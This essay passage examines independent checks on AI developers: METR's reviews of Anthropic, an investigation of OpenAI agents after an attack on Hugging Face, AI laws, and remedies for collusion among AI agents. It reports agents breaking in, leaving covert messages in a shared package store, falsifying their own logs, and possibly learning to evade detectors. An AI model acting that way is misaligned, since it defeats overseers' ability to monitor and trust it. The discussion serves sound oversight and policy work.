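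### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May: automated research | The report and some non-public material | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
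| October: misalignment | The internal report only | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| November: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have done the same, so the agreement is weak evidence of independence. METR's criticisms are better evidence, because such a reviewer would have left them out.

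In the May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. In March, too, METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers won't have that reassurance for a model that a developer uses only internally.

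Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

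That finding is a strong argument for outside review. Even a careful reader of everything Anthropic had published would have had too favourable a view of its monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses would help people evade it. But it could have kept the finding secret, because it had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's pre-publication checks.

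The terms had improved by November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Under these terms, a developer can't conceal that it has withheld an important fact.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September and compared it to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

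Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them.

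Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic and other developers have signed a White House accord that promises outside evaluation, so ending METR's access would be embarrassing, but the accord isn't legally binding. The charge of dependence is harder to judge. METR takes no payment for its independent assessments, whereas accounting firms depend on fees from the companies they audit. Accountants have stricter rules about personal ties, though, and METR could easily adopt similar ones by keeping staff with close friends at Anthropic off its reviews of the company.

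### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the conditions of their work. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs were out of scope.

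The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact non-public information and suggest other changes. After its comments, they corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

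Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It had planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them more complete data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators stand by their conclusions, which contradict OpenAI's explanation of why the agents broke in.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. OpenAI did not have to threaten them for this to happen. Any checker that needs an invitation has the same reason to be lenient, and disclosing that incentive helps readers but does not remove it.

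Working with several developers at once may reduce the pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. If one of the four drops out of the next study, its absence will be obvious, and METR can still report on the other three.

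### What the law requires

A developer can't withdraw a legal duty the way it can withdraw an invitation. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, explains that the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

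The fine is small compared with the sums involved. If a team saves $2 million in computing by leaving a monitor off, and the state has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine for a single violation is $100,000. The publicity might cost the developer far more. A bigger problem is that the developer can weaken its own framework first. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any.

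The law also requires developers to report most serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite similar but allows 72 hours.

Both SB 53 and California's general labour law protect whistleblowers. If staff who assess or manage risks report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The list of protected recipients in Kodama and Chen does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to METR may have less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general. That could matter in disputes over contact with METR, such as the one about OpenAI's three dismissals. If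 evaluators are to work inside developers, legislators should consider protecting reports to them too.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, goes further on outside checks. Signatories should have independent evaluators test each new leading model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Its eighth commitment, on who is responsible for what, requires someone to assess whether the developer's risk management is adequate and report to the board, but Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer decides who does this. An internal audit function would meet this requirement better than a manager who reviews their own department.

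Illinois comes closest to Sarbanes-Oxley. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in an American state to require large developers to have yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A chief executive who dislikes an auditor's findings will still have to have the company audited. But if managers choose and pay the auditor, Illinois will reproduce the arrangement that Congress ended for listed companies in 2002. A developer could avoid this by letting a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, whether or not the law requires it.

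### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require leading developers to assess their risks, admit outside testers and place evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block a dangerous training run. A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

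Under this plan the evaluators' access would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, which answers Gyges's strongest objection. The wait is also about as long as careful review currently takes. Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 67 and 83 days later. When the second review appeared, the models it covered were nearly four months old.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because fixed costs hurt small companies most, as they did under section 404. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Legislators can reduce the burden on small developers by exempting them, as the stricter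 parts of SB 53 do. A rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still be a good check, so each provision should be judged by what it would prevent.

A federal law could also remove checks by overriding state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. He found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Anyone assessing a federal proposal should list the state checks it would remove, such as the Illinois audits, beside the ones it would add.

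### Can agents check one another?

No board or regulator can read everything thousands of AI agents do, so developers will have other AI models do much of the checking. Idowu and colleagues examine which remedies for collusion among people could also work among AI agents.

| Remedy among people | Version for AI agents | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | Random examination and replay of logged work | Well, if agents can't alter the logs |
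| Separation of duties | The team that trains an agent doesn't set its monitor's thresholds | Well, because people carry it out |
| Outsiders on the approval chain | Reviewers built on different models | Fairly well, unless the models share blind spots |
| Staff rotation | New partners or model versions | Partly, because a copy brings the same habits |
| Dismissal or a ban | Exclusion from the system | Badly, if a developer can rename or copy the agent |
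| Leniency for the first to confess | A reward for reporting other agents | Uncertain |

Penalties are the control that most clearly fails with AI agents. A clerk caught stealing loses a job and a reputation and can't start again as somebody else, but a developer can ban an agent and run a slightly modified copy under a new name the next day. A ban therefore has to cover the underlying model and everything derived from it, and Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

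Penalties during training are different because they change the agent itself. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, software agents learned to collude to keep prices high. When the researchers penalised an agent for charging more than the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Real oversight rarely has anything so easy to measure, and an agent penalised whenever a detector catches it may learn to avoid the detector.

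Leniency relies on each conspirator caring mostly about itself, which may not hold for AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents at OpenAI risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. An agent like that might not betray its partners for a reward. Other agents could learn to make false accusations, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward.

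Restricting communication should make collusion harder, but agents may find another channel. Agents at OpenAI left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages that they needed for their work. They also learned to falsify parts of their own records, making it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A developer should therefore keep the logs where no agent can write to them.

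Investigators can also copy AI agents to run tests that they could never run on people. Suppose two agents, one acting and one reviewing, let a harmful payment through. The investigator can replay the situation 100 times with the message channel between the agents open and 100 times with it closed. If the reviewer approves the payment 30 times with the channel open and five times with it closed, the messages probably affect its decision, and closing the channel should help. If the reviewer approves it 30 times in both cases, the two agents probably share a weakness, and the developer needs a different model as the reviewer.

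Some experimental evidence supports using different models. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which collusion among language-model agents fell when there were more agents and when their underlying algorithms differed. To get that variety, a large developer may have to buy a competitor's model and decide how much of its own work to share with that model.

### What independent checks cost

Each outsider given access to a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public models, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. If five outside organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least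 one is almost 10%. The risk is lower if evaluators work on the developer's own equipment, but the developer can then see what they are looking at and quickly lock them out.

Delay is easier to estimate. Gomez and colleagues cite one major model release about every 110 days. The European code recommends giving evaluators 20 business days, which is 28 calendar days, or about a quarter of that interval. A developer can do other work in the meantime, and the delay is worthwhile if the review catches a serious fault. But it gives managers a reason to ask for a narrower review whenever a competitor is about to release a model.

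Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing, which will take years. Until then, a handful of organisations will review most of the leading developers, and a mistake in METR's methods could affect its judgement of every developer it reviews. Repeatable tests would help, because a second group could run them and check the results.

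The scarcity of AI evaluators also makes capture more likely. An evaluator who wants a better-paid job will often seek one at the company they are reviewing, and a developer who is dissatisfied with one evaluator has few others to choose from. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years and restricts auditors from moving straight into senior finance jobs at a client. AI evaluators could follow similar rules, although the field has so few experts that each one lost would be hard to replace.

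A board that wants to know whether its evaluator is captured can ask for the last three findings that managers tried to soften or delay, and compare the first draft of each with the published version. If there are none, the board should speak to the evaluator's junior staff without the managers present.
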